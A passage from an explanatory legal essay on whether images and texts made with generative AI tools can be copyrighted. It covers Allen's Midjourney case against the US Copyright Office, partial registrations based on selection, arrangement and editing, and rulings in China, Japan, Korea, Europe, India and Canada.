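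This is hard to prove. In one passage of Allen's complaint, the women in his original vision wear space helmets and perform on a stage for an audience. In another, they have "orbs for heads" and stare through a portal in the middle of the hall. Both passages could describe the same picture, but either could also fit a very different one. He also says he was only "somewhat satisfied" with the last set of images. So he may have been sure about the dresses, the theatre and the round window, but accepted whatever Midjourney produced for the number of women, their poses and the light.

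Although the U.S. Copyright Office may be right that nothing shows Midjourney used the earlier prompts when it processed the last one, Allen says he learned from them which words worked and where to put them. Whatever he learned would appear in the later prompts, where a judge could compare it with the picture, but Allen withheld those prompts.

### A ruling on the disclaimer alone

The easiest way for Martinez to rule for the Office is to decide that Allen should have excluded part of the picture from his copyright claim. The U.S. Copyright Office says that Allen's motion mentions this disclaimer requirement only once and never seriously contests it, and asks the court to treat that as a concession. Allen had a chance to respond in his February reply, and the result may depend more on how he handled this point than on his arguments about cameras.

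Martinez could rule on the disclaimer without deciding whether prompts can ever make someone an author. Allen would have nothing to exclude if he had authored the whole Midjourney image, but Martinez could assume that Allen authored some of it and still find that Midjourney supplied more than a de minimis amount of the rest. Allen has made that finding easier by claiming only that "at least some" of the picture reflects his decisions.

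Allen could answer by comparing his picture to a photograph. Photographers don't normally exclude the sky or a church from their applications, although they created neither. The Office's brief suggests a reply, because it says that the AI material in Allen's picture was "not obvious" from the copy he submitted. A viewer doesn't need to be told that a photographer did not build the church, but would need to be told which parts of Allen's picture a machine had made. This is a sensible distinction for a public register, and it would let the Office win without a ruling on prompts.

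### How closely can the judge second-guess the Office?

Allen sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge decisions by federal agencies. A court can overturn a decision that is "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or contrary to law. Martinez's freedom to disagree with the agency depends on the kind of question he is answering.

On questions of fact, the judge has to accept the Office's finding if substantial evidence supports it, even if he would have reached a different conclusion. Substantial evidence means evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. He decides questions of law himself. Until 2024, judges often had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, though a judge can still find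 an agency's reading persuasive.

The parties disagree about what this means for the U.S. Copyright Office's refusal to register Allen's work. Allen says the court should give the Office's decision some weight but review the facts and the law afresh. The Office says that *Loper Bright* does not affect its decision because it applied a settled legal standard to the facts, and that courts should respect its long experience of deciding what copyright covers.

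Three statements from the dispute show what is at stake:

- Midjourney does not treat prompts as direct instructions. This is a finding of fact about a product, and the Office has Midjourney's own documentation to support it.
- A person who supplies instructions for a machine to interpret is not an author. This is a reading of the Copyright Act, so Martinez should decide it without deferring to the Office.
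- Allen's prompts conveyed ideas and not expression. This applies the law to the facts, and each side would put it in the category that helps its case.

The Office's claim that the standard is settled seems too strong. Everyone agrees that an author must create expression, but no appeals court has said what that requires of someone using an image generator. Some of the cases the Office cites for deference also predate *Loper Bright*, including a 1983 decision that deferred to its "interpretation of the law". Allen also overreaches when he cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a jury is not bound by the Office's view. That remark concerned a suit against an alleged copier, where the court makes its own decision about copyright. Allen has sued the Office, so his demand for a jury trial looks out of place.

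### A record without the prompts

A court reviewing an agency's decision normally considers only the material the agency had when it decided. Crews mentioned this rule in January 2025 without deciding how it applied to Allen. If Martinez follows it, he will have Allen's general description, Midjourney's documentation, examples of other people's prompts, and versions of the picture from before and after editing, but none of the prompts Allen wrote for it.

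Allen cites three exceptions that the Tenth Circuit allows in "extremely limited" circumstances. A court can look beyond the agency's record if the agency ignored something relevant, if it relied on something missing from the record, or if later evidence shows whether it was right. None of these exceptions fits the prompts well. The Office asked for the prompts, and Allen could have supplied them at any point over the following year, so a judge is unlikely to fault the Office for ignoring evidence he refused to hand over.

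The missing prompts help the Office, but they also limit how widely a ruling in its favor would apply. The Office argues that the wording doesn't matter because even a very detailed prompt would have left out major elements of the picture. That is plausible for such a complicated scene, but the Office has not read the prompts. If Martinez accepts the argument, his ruling will have little bearing on someone who saved every prompt and can match the words to the image.

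The age of the technology also limits the ruling's reach. Allen says he used version 2 of Midjourney, and the Office leaves newer editing models out of the case. Even after a finding that Allen could not control a 2022 system, someone could still argue that they controlled one from 2026.

### The possible outcomes

Allen asked the court in his complaint to order the U.S. Copyright Office to register his picture. The Office says that courts can't do this in a suit of this kind and can only send an application back for another decision. It cites a 1992 ruling in which the D.C. Circuit sent an application from the games company Atari back to the Register of Copyrights for the second time. If the Office is right, Allen could win in court and the Office could refuse his application again, with better reasons.

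| Possible ruling | What it would say about prompting | What could happen next |
|---|---|---|
| The Office wins because Allen should have excluded at least part of the image | Almost nothing | Allen appeals, or applies again with a disclaimer |
| The Office wins because the evidence supports its finding about his prompts | Prompts like the ones he described did not give him enough control over this system | Applicants with better records or newer tools can still try |
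| The Office wins because prompts are only ever instructions | Prompts alone never make someone an author, however detailed they are | Allen has a clear legal question to take to the Tenth Circuit |
| Allen wins because the Office used the wrong test or explained itself badly | It depends on the test the judge sets out | The Office decides the application again and may refuse again |
| Allen wins because his prompts made him the author of the whole image | Prompting alone can be enough | The Office has to decide again on that basis, and the government very likely tries to appeal |

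The most likely outcome seems to be that the Office wins on one or both of the first two grounds, because Allen's record is thin, the standard for reviewing factual findings is deferential, and judges tend to prefer narrow grounds. A ruling that prompts can never be enough would go further than the conclusion in the Office's report, which covers only the technology of the time. A ruling that Allen authored the whole image would be the most surprising, because Martinez would have to find that prompts he has not seen determined details Allen never claims to have specified.

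A decision by Martinez would not bind any other judge, even in Colorado. A Tenth Circuit decision would bind the federal courts in Colorado and five other states, and lawyers elsewhere would cite it. The appeals court would review the Office's refusal without deferring to Martinez, but on the same record. It could also rule on a narrower ground than he did. For example, if he had ruled that prompts never count as authorship, the Tenth Circuit could uphold the refusal because of the missing disclaimer and leave the larger question open.

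The government might have trouble appealing if it lost. Appeals courts generally review only final decisions, and an order sending a case back to an agency often isn't final. The Tenth Circuit makes exceptions for important legal questions that might otherwise go unreviewed, and a ruling that prompting is authorship would be a good candidate for one.

Whatever the outcome of this case, Allen can sue an alleged copier despite the Copyright Office's refusal to register his work. The court in that suit would not be limited to the Office's record, so he could use his prompts as evidence if he were willing to disclose them.

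## What do selecting, arranging and editing earn?

Allen insisted on registering his whole picture. Other AI users have accepted registrations covering only part of a work, usually their own words or their selection and arrangement of the system's output. These registrations show which contributions beyond prompting the Copyright Office will register, though a court could disagree with any of them.

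The idea that someone can own an arrangement of material no human wrote is older than generative AI. In *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), both sides believed that celestial beings had authored the book in dispute. The U.S. Copyright Office cited the case in its 2023 guidance for the rule that such a book can have copyright only if there is "human selection and arrangement of the revelations". The Ninth Circuit found enough human selection and arrangement because people had put questions to the beings, and their questions had shaped the order of the answers. This supported a copyright in the arrangement but did not make anyone the author of the revelations. The process closely resembles prompting a chatbot and compiling its answers.

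### A comic book with generated pictures

"Zarya of the Dawn" is a comic by Kris Kashtanova, who wrote the text and used Midjourney to make the pictures, entering what they called "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". The US Copyright Office registered the comic on 15 September 2022, according to Cooley's *US Copyright Office Grants Limited Registration for AI-Generated Graphic Novel* (2023). It began cancelling the registration when it discovered that Kashtanova had not disclosed using Midjourney. On 21 February 2023, it decided to replace the registration with a narrower one.

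The new registration covers the text and the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of that text "and artwork generated by artificial intelligence", as quoted in Knowing Machines' *Registration of "Zarya of the Dawn"*. The Office found that Kashtanova had made creative choices about which pictures to include and where to put the pictures and words on each page. It did not accept that Kashtanova was the author of any single picture as Midjourney had produced it.

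Kashtanova had also edited some of the pictures. In one they changed Zarya's lips and mouth, according to Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright?*, a law firm's account of the decision. The Office called the changes "too minor and imperceptible to supply the necessary creativity for copyright protection", as Gizmodo quotes it. But the U.S. Copyright Office notes in its *Allen* brief that, according to the same decision, edits to individual images "could provide human authorship", in which case the new certificate would cover them. So an artist can probably own the visible repainting of a generated face, but not a slight change to the corner of its mouth. The Office did not say how much repainting is enough.

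### What can a rival copy?

Lawyers call copyright in a selection and arrangement "thin", because a rival can take the material as long as they leave the arrangement. Suppose an artist registers a comic on the same terms as "Zarya of the Dawn". One page has four generated pictures: a woman waking in a ruined greenhouse, a key in her hand, a locked door and a flooded city. The door fills a tall panel on the right, the other three pictures are stacked on the left, and the artist wrote the dialogue. A rival then copies parts of the page and sells them. Assuming the rival has no defence such as fair use, the likely results are these:

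| What the rival copies | Does it infringe? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The greenhouse picture, printed on a poster | No | No human authored the picture, and one picture does not reproduce the arrangement |
| The panel layout, filled with the rival's own pictures | Almost certainly not | One tall panel beside three small ones is a common format, and the copyright covers the arrangement of this particular material |
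| All four pictures in the same places, with new dialogue | Very likely | The rival has taken both the selection and the arrangement |
| The four pictures in a different order, mixed with ten others | Probably not | The rival has made a different selection and arrangement |
| The dialogue, with new pictures | Yes, unless it is only a stock line such as "Who's there?" | The artist wrote the words and has an ordinary copyright in them |

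The outcomes in the third and fourth rows are the hardest to predict, because a rival can change a layout a little at a time. In *Satava v. Lowry* (2003), a dispute over glass jellyfish sculptures, the Ninth Circuit held that a thin copyright prevents only "virtually identical" copying. If a court applied that standard to the comic, moving two of the pictures might avoid infringement. The dialogue has stronger protection, since a close paraphrase or a translation can infringe too.

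Critics object most to the first row. *(Hu)Man vs. Machine* (2025), a law review article, argues that creators "can only hope to protect" the arrangement, which leaves their work open to "unfair exploitation". How much this matters depends on what the artist sells. Someone who pirates the whole comic infringes the copyright in the words and in the arrangement, so an artist who sells books is fairly safe. An artist who sells posters and T-shirts of the heroine has much less protection, because those use one picture at a time.

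 The remedy proposed in *(Hu)Man vs. Machine* is for the Office to reconsider its position on prompts, which would protect the posters as well.

### A novel made from ChatGPT's sentences

Elisa Shupe, a retired US Army veteran, applied in October 2023 to register a novel she had written with ChatGPT. The Office refused. She appealed, arguing that she could finish the book only with the chatbot's help because of her disabilities, which include cognitive impairments. The Decoder reports that she compared this help to an amputee's prosthesis. According to Klemchuk's *AI-Created Book Wins Copyright, but There's a Catch*, her appeal also described 14-hour workdays and set ChatGPT's text beside her final version. The appeal cited the "Zarya" registration as well.

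The Office did not address the disability argument. In April 2024 it registered her claim, but only to the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the text ChatGPT generated. It backdated the registration to 10 October 2023, the day she first applied, as *Author Granted Copyright Over Book with AI-Generated Text* reports.

This result is odd because Hogan Lovells' *Windows into the Future* reports that Shupe said she had modified nearly every sentence. The Office's rules let people claim creative changes to AI text, so any sentence she had substantially rewritten should have been partly hers. Perhaps her changes were too small, or perhaps the Office accepted the narrower argument in her appeal and saw no need to go further. A writer in the same position would do well to claim both the edits and the arrangement.

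News reports said that the registration stops people from copying the whole book but not its individual sentences. Someone who copies a chapter word for word probably infringes too, because they also copy the order in which Shupe put the sentences. Someone who has a chatbot retell the chapter in new sentences probably doesn't, because they haven't copied her arrangement of the text. If a person had written every word of the book, a retelling that followed its plot and characters closely enough could infringe.

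### Starting from a drawing

A month after losing copyright protection for the pictures in "Zarya of the Dawn", Kashtanova applied to register a single image, "Rose Enigma". This time they had drawn a masklike face with roses by hand, then given Stable Diffusion the drawing and a short prompt asking for a photorealistic "young cyborg woman" with flowers coming out of her head.

Kashtanova's lawyers wanted the Office to recognise Kashtanova as the author of the whole image. According to Law360 (2023), they argued that the image was "not random" because anyone who used the same models with the same text and drawing would get the same result. As with a fixed seed, this shows only that the result is repeatable. The Office registered the parts of the drawing that were still visible in the image. Copyright Alliance lists them as the outline of the mask, the position of the nose, mouth and cheekbones,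 the arrangement of the stems and rosebuds, and the shape and placement of four leaves. Kashtanova gave up any claim to the realistic modelling of the nose, lips and rosebuds, and to the lighting and shadows.

A rival could therefore use the same lighting on a different face, but could not copy the whole image without also copying Kashtanova's drawing. The pictures in the comic lack this protection, so anyone can copy them whole. An artist who wants to stop people from selling prints of a single image is better off starting with a drawing than with a prompt.

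In its note on the certificate, the Office says that the human contribution must be "separable from the non-human expression". It presumably means that someone can tell the two contributions apart by comparing the image with the drawing, since nobody can literally separate the position of a nose from the nose the system rendered there. The Office refused to register another image, "Suryast", partly because the photograph its maker had supplied was no longer clearly visible in it.

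### Thirty-five edits to one image

Kent Keirsey runs Invoke, which sells AI image software. He made "A Single Piece of American Cheese" to show that pictures made with such software could qualify for copyright. It shows a stained-glass face with a third eye and flowing golden hair. PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025) says that Keirsey began with a generated image and made roughly 35 edits by inpainting.

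Invoke applied to register the image in August 2024, and the Office refused because it saw no human authorship. The company then sent a time-lapse video and an explanation of what Keirsey had done. On 30 January 2025, the day after publishing its report on copyright and AI, the Office registered the image. The Office wrote that the "selection, arrangement, and coordination of the AI-generated material" showed enough human authorship. The registration names Invoke as the author because Keirsey made the image as its employee.

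Invoke (2025) says it claimed the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted parts, but not the parts themselves. Collages have always worked this way, so someone who makes one from other people's photographs can own the composition without owning any of the photographs. A reader commenting on a blog post about the case found the distinction absurd, because it meant that putting the cheese on top of the head was human artistry but the cheese was not, though the same objection would apply to collages.

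A more serious difficulty is how little the edits changed. In the Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025), William Patry puts the first output beside the final image and remarks, "Not much difference, one might say." He adds that the changes took only ten minutes. The time doesn't matter, but if the face, hair and background were already in the first output, Keirsey did not arrange them. The copyright can cover only what his edits added to the arrangement.

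Copying the final image exactly would probably infringe, but someone could copy the first output and get a very similar picture without taking anything of Keirsey's. If a rival's version fell between the two, a court would have to work out which features came from the edits, and the certificate would not help much with that.

Edward Lee, the law professor who supports Allen, sees the registration as part of a real change at the Office. In *Has the Copyright Office become more receptive to AI-generated works?* (2025), published on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, he writes that the 2023 guidance mentioned selection and arrangement but barely explained how to do either with AI, while the 2025 report discusses inpainting in detail. By March 2025 the Office had registered several more works on this basis.

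The Office does not usually publish its reasons for registering a work, so these few cases reveal more than the thousands of registrations it has granted. *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* (Ladhani, 2026) reviewed six key decisions in July 2026, and the most recent was still the one on Keirsey's image.

### Why does choosing one picture earn nothing?

Choosing a set of pictures for the comic helped Kashtanova get a copyright in the whole, but choosing each picture from the many that Midjourney offered did not. In its 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office defends giving no credit for choosing a single picture by quoting the Kernochan Center, which said that "selection of a single output is not itself a creative act". The Office does not explain why many such selections should be different.

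There is a reasonable explanation for treating a single chosen picture differently from an arranged collection. A person who picks one finished picture has not changed how its parts relate to each other. If it shows a woman beside a window with the light behind her, the system put them there. But a person who picks forty pictures and puts them in order has created relationships between them that were not in any of the outputs, as an editor does in compiling a poetry anthology.

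This also explains why the Office generally won't register an arrangement of only two or three elements. The Ninth Circuit said in the jellyfish case that a combination of unprotected elements can be copyrighted only if there are enough of them and their arrangement is original enough. Keirsey's 35 edits were evidently enough for the Office, but it is unknown whether eight would have been.

The arithmetic used earlier for Allen's prompts gives a rough idea of the difference. Picking one of his 2,496 images conveyed about 11.3 bits of information. Invoke says that Keirsey chose from several versions of each region. With four versions each time, 35 choices would convey up to 70 bits. Deciding where to make each edit could add far more, up to about 395 bits if each of the 35 locations were one square picked from a 50-by-50 grid.

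These are upper limits. If Keirsey replaced a bad eye drawn by the system, the face had already determined where the new one had to go. Adding something unexpected, such as a third eye, is much better evidence of arrangement than repairing a flaw.

### What if the edits are prompted too?

The Office treats inpainting more favourably than prompts alone, but inpainting usually needs prompts too. Keirsey used a new prompt to generate new elements for each region he chose, according to Michael Best's *AI-Generated Art*.

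In ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on "selection, coordination, and arrangement"* (2025), Lee therefore calls the distinction between prompts and inpainting false. He thinks the only question should be whether the person made a minimally creative selection or arrangement, by whatever means. Ladhani, by contrast, describes Keirsey as erasing and adjusting parts of the image manually, and says that his claim would likely have failed if he had simply told Stable Diffusion to make the changes. But according to Michael Best, a large part of what Keirsey did was tell the system what to put in each region. If that is right, the Office would probably have refused the image under Ladhani's test.

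The Office's distinction is easier to defend for placement than for content. A user who draws around part of a picture chooses the place directly instead of relying on the system to interpret a phrase such as "on the left". The rest of the picture stays as it was, so each choice adds to the earlier ones. On the Office's account of his system, Allen could only accept or reject a whole image. The user's control over placement supports the copyright Invoke claimed, which covers where the parts go but not the parts themselves.

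Even for placement, the difference is one of degree. Suppose a prompt asks for a lighthouse at the left edge, a ship at the right and a storm cloud directly above the ship, and the picture shows that. The user chose those positions too. The Office could object that the prompt leaves the exact positions open, but so does a loosely drawn region, because the system decides where to put things inside it. A better objection is that three objects are too few, but it would not apply to a prompt that successfully placed thirty.

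The distinction is harder to maintain for models that edit a picture from plain-English instructions, which the Office left out of its argument in *Allen*. A user can tell such a model to move the lamp, then raise the window, then add a cat under the table. If everything else stays the same, the choices add up as they did for Keirsey, even though the user never outlines an area to edit. Someone who made 35 such changes and kept a record of them would have nearly as good a claim as Keirsey's. The claim would be weaker if the model also changed things the user had not mentioned.

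A person can also make many edits without earning copyright. The digital models in *Meshwerks* took a lot of handwork but earned no copyright, because the vehicles' appearance came from Toyota's designers. Similarly, someone who fixes 35 small flaws in a generated picture may end up with only a cleaner version of the system's composition. A court should ask which relationships between the parts of the finished picture come from the person's choices.

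The Office's approach also gives people a reason to make changes they don't need. A designer who is happy with the first output has nothing to register, but might have something after ten minutes of inpainting. The registration would protect less than it appears to, because a rival could still copy everything the designer left unchanged.

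## How do other countries answer the question?

Courts and copyright offices abroad mostly agree with their American counterparts that an AI system cannot be an author, but they disagree about what a person has to do to be one. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, doesn't define "author", so each country decides who qualifies under its own law. A Beijing court recognized copyright in a picture made by prompting alone, while courts in Prague and Munich denied it on similar facts.

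### Four pictures in Beijing

In February 2023, a man surnamed Li used Stable Diffusion to make a photorealistic portrait of a young woman. He posted it on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media site, tagged as an AI illustration. A man surnamed Liu then used it without permission to illustrate a poem on another site. Li sued for an apology and 5,000 yuan. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court held that the picture was a work of art and that Li was its author. It ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan (about $70), the lowest sum the statute allows.

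The judgment records how Li made the picture. He downloaded a ready-made package of the software and two models that other people had shared online. He typed a list of things he wanted, including dreamy black eyes, reddish-brown plaits, evening light and film grain, and a much longer list of things to avoid. He produced the first picture with the number of steps set to 33, the prompt strength (the w in the formula given earlier) to 9, and the seed to 2692150200. He changed the weight of one of the models for the second picture and lowered the seed by one for the third. For the fourth, which Liu copied, he added nine phrases, such as "cool pose" and an instruction to look at the camera.

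Li's prompting took less work than some accounts suggest. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Beijing Internet Court grants copyright to AI-generated image for the first time* (2024) reports that Li "selected over 150 prompts", but these were words and short phrases, not separate attempts like Jason Allen's 624. By a count of the lists in the judgment, Li typed 34 phrases describing what he wanted and wrote eight of the terms describing what he didn't want. He copied the other terms describing what he didn't want from a list shared on a forum.

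The judges accepted that the model had basically "drawn" the lines and colours. They relied on Li's own choices, which they thought expressed his taste and judgment. He had designed the figure through his prompts, used the settings to arrange the composition, and made adjustments after seeing the first result.

The Beijing Internet Court also considered the US Copyright Office's comparison of the user to a client who commissions a painter, but reached the opposite conclusion. A painter has a will and makes their own choices in the picture, so the painter is normally the author. The court reasoned that a model has no will and is not a legal person, so the user was simply using a tool. The model's developers were not authors either, because they had not intended to make this picture and their licence claimed no rights in the output.

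This explains why nobody else owned the picture, but not why Li did. The court needed to find that Li's choices had determined enough of the picture, and its evidence for that was weak. Li changed some phrases and settings in front of the judges and got different pictures, which they took as a sign that different users would produce different results. But lowering the seed by one also produced a different picture, and Li could not have known what picture he would get from either seed.

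Even so, the judgment is more cautious than its reputation suggests. The judges wrote that each case depends on its facts, and that a person's claim is stronger the more specifically they describe the picture's elements and composition. They also openly argued that copyright should encourage people to create with the newest tools, an argument the US Copyright Office considered and rejected.

### Did China change its mind?

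Another Chinese court, in Changshu, Jiangsu province, soon protected an AI-assisted picture. *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the case, which concerned an image of half a heart floating on water, with its reflection completing the shape. The plaintiff, surnamed Lin, had made the image with Midjourney and refined it in Photoshop. That editing gave Lin a stronger claim than Li, at least in theory.

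The first refusal came that same month from Zhangjiagang, a city in the same province. A designer surnamed Feng had used Midjourney to make three pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs. She posted them with her prompt on Xiaohongshu, hoping to interest furniture manufacturers. *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) quotes the prompt as "Children's chair with jelly texture, shape of cute pink butterfly, glass texture, light background". When a company sold similar chairs, she sued. The court held on 19 March 2025 that neither the pictures nor the prompts had copyright, according to China Law Insight. Feng could not reproduce the pictures for the court or show records of how she had refined them.

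Neither side appealed, so the decision is final between Feng and the company. But a local court's ruling does not bind other Chinese courts, and Asia Business Daily's *AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright* goes too far in saying that the lack of an appeal gives the decision the effect of a precedent.

Later in 2025, the Beijing Internet Court rejected a copyright claim by a plaintiff surnamed Zhou. The defendant said they had chosen the material and written the prompts together. Zhou had kept no records from the AI software and offered only a re-creation made during the lawsuit. SLW's *Beijing Internet Court requires evidence of creative effort to claim copyright protection* reports that the court dismissed the re-creation as an "after-the-fact simulation". Linklaters' *China* also describes the missing records as decisive.

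Li won even though his main evidence was also a re-creation, a video he made for the lawsuit. He ran his original phrases, settings and seed again and got the disputed picture back, whereas Zhou used a software function that writes a description of a finished picture. Such a description shows what the picture looks like but not what anyone typed to make it. Li also faced a weaker challenge. Liu, for whom the judgment lists no lawyer, said he was unsure whether Li had any rights but offered no evidence against Li's account, and the judges repeatedly relied on the lack of contrary evidence.

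Differences in the evidence seem to explain most of the change in the rulings. Chinese courts still ask whether the person made an original intellectual contribution, but they have become less willing to assume it. The Zhangjiagang ruling may also reflect a real disagreement about how much contribution is enough. Feng's published prompt specified a shape, a colour, two textures and a background, but nothing about the chair's proportions or how the wings met the seat. Li's list was longer but also left most of the composition open. A judge as strict as the one in Zhangjiagang might well have refused him copyright.

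A Shanghai court added to the doubt on 6 November 2025, when it decided that six sets of English prompts had no copyright, so copying them could not infringe it. Their creator had used them in 2022 to make Midjourney pictures of jellyfish, koi, mushrooms and other natural subjects. According to China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026), the prompts asked for the style of the Art Nouveau artist Alphonse Mucha, on papyrus, laid out like pages of a biological encyclopedia. Barry Sookman's *Copyright in AI prompts* (2026) calls the lawsuit a case of first impression, though the Zhangjiagang court had already refused to protect Feng's prompts.

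The Shanghai court did not have to decide who owns a picture made from a prompt. But if a list of subjects and styles shows too little of its writer's individuality to be protected as text, it is harder to argue that writing the list makes someone the author of the picture. A prompter would also have to rely, as Li did, on the settings, the adjustments and the choice of the final picture.

### Japan and South Korea

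The case with the most prompts comes from Japan. In November 2025, police in Chiba prefecture referred a man to prosecutors on suspicion of using someone else's AI-generated image on a book cover without permission. The image's creator, who used Stable Diffusion, told the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* that he had entered more than 20,000 prompts.

A referral only passes a case to prosecutors, who decide whether to bring charges. This one shows that the police thought the image could have copyright, but it is not a court ruling. News reports nevertheless treated it as a breakthrough for AI art.

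Japan's Copyright Act protects the creative expression of thoughts or sentiments, and the Agency for Cultural Affairs explained in 2024 how it interprets this standard for AI-generated material. Under its guidance, detailed instructions count in the user's favour if they amount to creative expression, but not if they convey only ideas, however long they are. The number of attempts doesn't count by itself, but it can help when the user checks each output and revises the prompt in response. Picking one picture from many isn't enough. If a person edits the output creatively, copyright can protect the edited part even if it doesn't protect the rest.

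The Agency's approach is close to Allen's best argument, that his 624 prompts were evidence of intention. The US Copyright Office, by contrast, compares revising a prompt to rolling dice again. Under the Japanese guidance, the creator of the Chiba image should be able to win if his records show him steering the picture towards a result he had in mind. The 20,000 prompts would add very little to his case if the records show that he generated thousands of pictures until he liked one.

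South Korea has taken much the same approach as the United States took to "Zarya of the Dawn". In December 2023, the Korea Copyright Commission registered "AI Suro's Wife", a film made largely with generative AI, as a compilation. The registration protects the way its makers selected and arranged the generated material, but not the individual images. Under official guidance issued around the same time, output with no creative human contribution cannot be registered. The American and Korean registration authorities reached the same compromise within a year of each other, which is some evidence that it fits fairly naturally into existing law.

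### Free and creative choices in Europe

In the European Union, a work must be its author's "own intellectual creation". The EU's Court of Justice explained in *Painer*, a 2011 case about portrait photographs, that an author creates such a work by making "free and creative choices". A photographer can choose the background, pose and lighting, then the framing and angle, and later the developing technique. The Court held that a photographer can use these choices to give even a portrait a "personal touch".

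The European standard is less generous to prompters than it sounds, because their choices have to appear in the work. Someone who asks for a portrait in soft light has made one of the choices on the Court's list but has left the framing and the angle to the system. So, like the American control test, the European standard depends on how much of the visible result came from the person.

The Municipal Court in Prague considered this question in October 2023. A man had asked DALL-E for a picture of two parties signing a business contract in a formal setting, such as a law office in Prague, with only their hands visible. A law firm used the picture on its website, and he sued. The court ruled against him partly because his only evidence that he had made the picture with that prompt was his own word. It added that the prompt might be the theme of a work, or an idea, which copyright does not protect.

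The lack of proof would have been enough to defeat the claim in the Prague case, though people often cite the ruling as a rejection of prompting in general. The prompt was also about as easy to reject as Feng's, because its only unusual visual decision was to show nothing but hands, an idea many photographers have had.

In February 2026, a local court in Munich refused to protect three logos that the plaintiff had made by prompting an AI system. The court accepted that a person could become an author through prompts if their creative choices shaped the output clearly enough, but it found that the plaintiff had given instructions and left the design to the system. Prompting might therefore be enough for copyright in Germany, while the US Copyright Office says it is not enough for now. No one yet knows what kind of prompt would qualify.

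Italy's copyright act has expressly required human authorship since October 2025, when Law 132/2025 took effect. The amended act protects works of *human* intellect, including those made with the help of AI, so long as they result from the author's intellectual work. It does not specify how much intellectual work is enough, so an Italian judge will have roughly the same problem as an American judge reading *Thaler*.

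In a March 2026 resolution, the European Parliament said that content generated entirely by AI should remain outside copyright. The resolution is not legislation, and it leaves the existing standard in place for works made partly by a person.

### The same sunset in three countries

Ankit Sahni, an intellectual property lawyer in New Delhi, tried to register the same image, "Suryast", in India, Canada and the United States, in what he calls "legal test cases". This comes close to a natural experiment, because comparisons between countries usually involve different images as well as different laws.

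Sahni made the image with an app called RAGHAV, which redraws one picture in the style of another. He gave it a photograph he had taken of a sunset, a copy of Vincent van Gogh's "The Starry Night", and a number for how strongly to apply Van Gogh's style. The app supplied the brushstrokes, colours and textures.

| Country | What the copyright office did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| India | Registered the image with Sahni and RAGHAV as co-authors | The office issued a withdrawal notice, but the entry stayed on the public list |
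| Canada | Registered it on 1 December 2021 with the same co-authors | A legal clinic asked the Federal Court to remove or correct the entry |
| United States | Refused it, then refused two requests to reconsider | The Review Board's refusal of December 2023 was the Office's final decision |

Only the U.S. Copyright Office explained its decision at any length. It treated "Suryast" as a derivative work based on Sahni's photograph, so he had to be the author of what was new in it. The Office found that the new material came from the app and not from Sahni "or any other human author".

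Sahni replied that RAGHAV was only an "assistive software tool". He argued that he had made the creative decisions by choosing the photograph, the style image and the amount of style to transfer (Skadden, *Copyright Office Rejects Application for AI-Generated Work Based on a Photograph*, 2023). The Review Board disagreed, concluding that he "exerted insufficient creative control over RAGHAV's creation of the Work" (quoted in Internet and Technology Law).

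The Board's conclusion is persuasive on these facts. By choosing Van Gogh, Sahni chose only a style, and the number he entered set how strongly it was applied, not where any brushstroke went. Taking the photograph was creative, but that supports a copyright in the photograph, which the refusal did not affect. Sahni might have done better if more of his sunset had remained recognisable, as Kris Kashtanova's drawing did in "Rose Enigma".

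Canada registered the picture without any official looking at it or deciding that an app could be an author. Its copyright office registers online applications automatically and does not accept copies of the works. The *Memorandum of Fact and Law of the Applicant*, filed by CIPPIC, the legal clinic that challenged the registration, quotes an email in which the office wrote that it "DOES NOT VERIFY OWNERSHIP". Law firms in several countries mistakenly reported the registration as a disagreement with the United States.

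The certificate still has legal effect. Under Canada's Copyright Act, a court presumes that a registered work has copyright and that the registered owner holds it, unless someone proves otherwise. The Samuelson-Glushko Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic at the University of Ottawa first asked the office to correct the entry. When the office declined, the clinic went to the Federal Court on 8 July 2024.

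CIPPIC argues that an author must be human and that a work must involve "skill and judgment", the Canadian standard of originality. It says Sahni's selection of three inputs was trivial and mechanical, and points out that "The Starry Night" is a stock example in tutorials for this kind of software. Sahni and the app's creator, Raghav Gupta, both gave sworn statements about how the app works. These support CIPPIC's case because they include the admission that a user "may not be able to control what image the RAGHAV will generate".

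In Washington, Sahni argued that the RAGHAV app was a tool and that he was the author. In Canada, according to CIPPIC's summary, he argues that RAGHAV made its own "distinct and independent interpretation" of his inputs and deserves credit as a co-author. He also says that Canadian law already recognises non-human makers of films. Each argument matches the application he had filed in that country. But they can't easily both be true, because the more independently the app interpreted his inputs, the less of the picture he can claim.

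The court could end the case without addressing AI if it decides that the public interest clinic that brought it had no right to sue. Only an "interested person" may ask the court to correct the register, and Excess Copyright's *Does Being Interested In Whether AI Can Be An Author Make For* (2026) questions whether such a clinic qualifies. Sahni takes no position on that.

The music industry has joined the case because a ruling might affect songs. Music Publishers Canada (2026) says the court allowed it to intervene in June 2026 and that it filed its arguments on 15 July. It argues that only a human can be an author, but asks the court to assess the person's skill and judgment case by case instead of applying a single rule to all AI-assisted works. No ruling had surfaced by early December.

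The "Suryast" case shows more about how countries register copyright than about their copyright law. The United States examined the claim and refused it, while Canada did not examine it. India's copyright office registered the work and later sought an explanation of RAGHAV's legal status as an "author", ThePrint reports. The office has since answered the same question about a different AI system.

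### Thaler's picture gets an author in India

Stephen Thaler owned the other machine. In May 2022 he applied in India to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", the picture he had failed to register in the United States. On the Indian form he listed his system, DABUS, as the author. Sahni was one of the lawyers who appeared for him.

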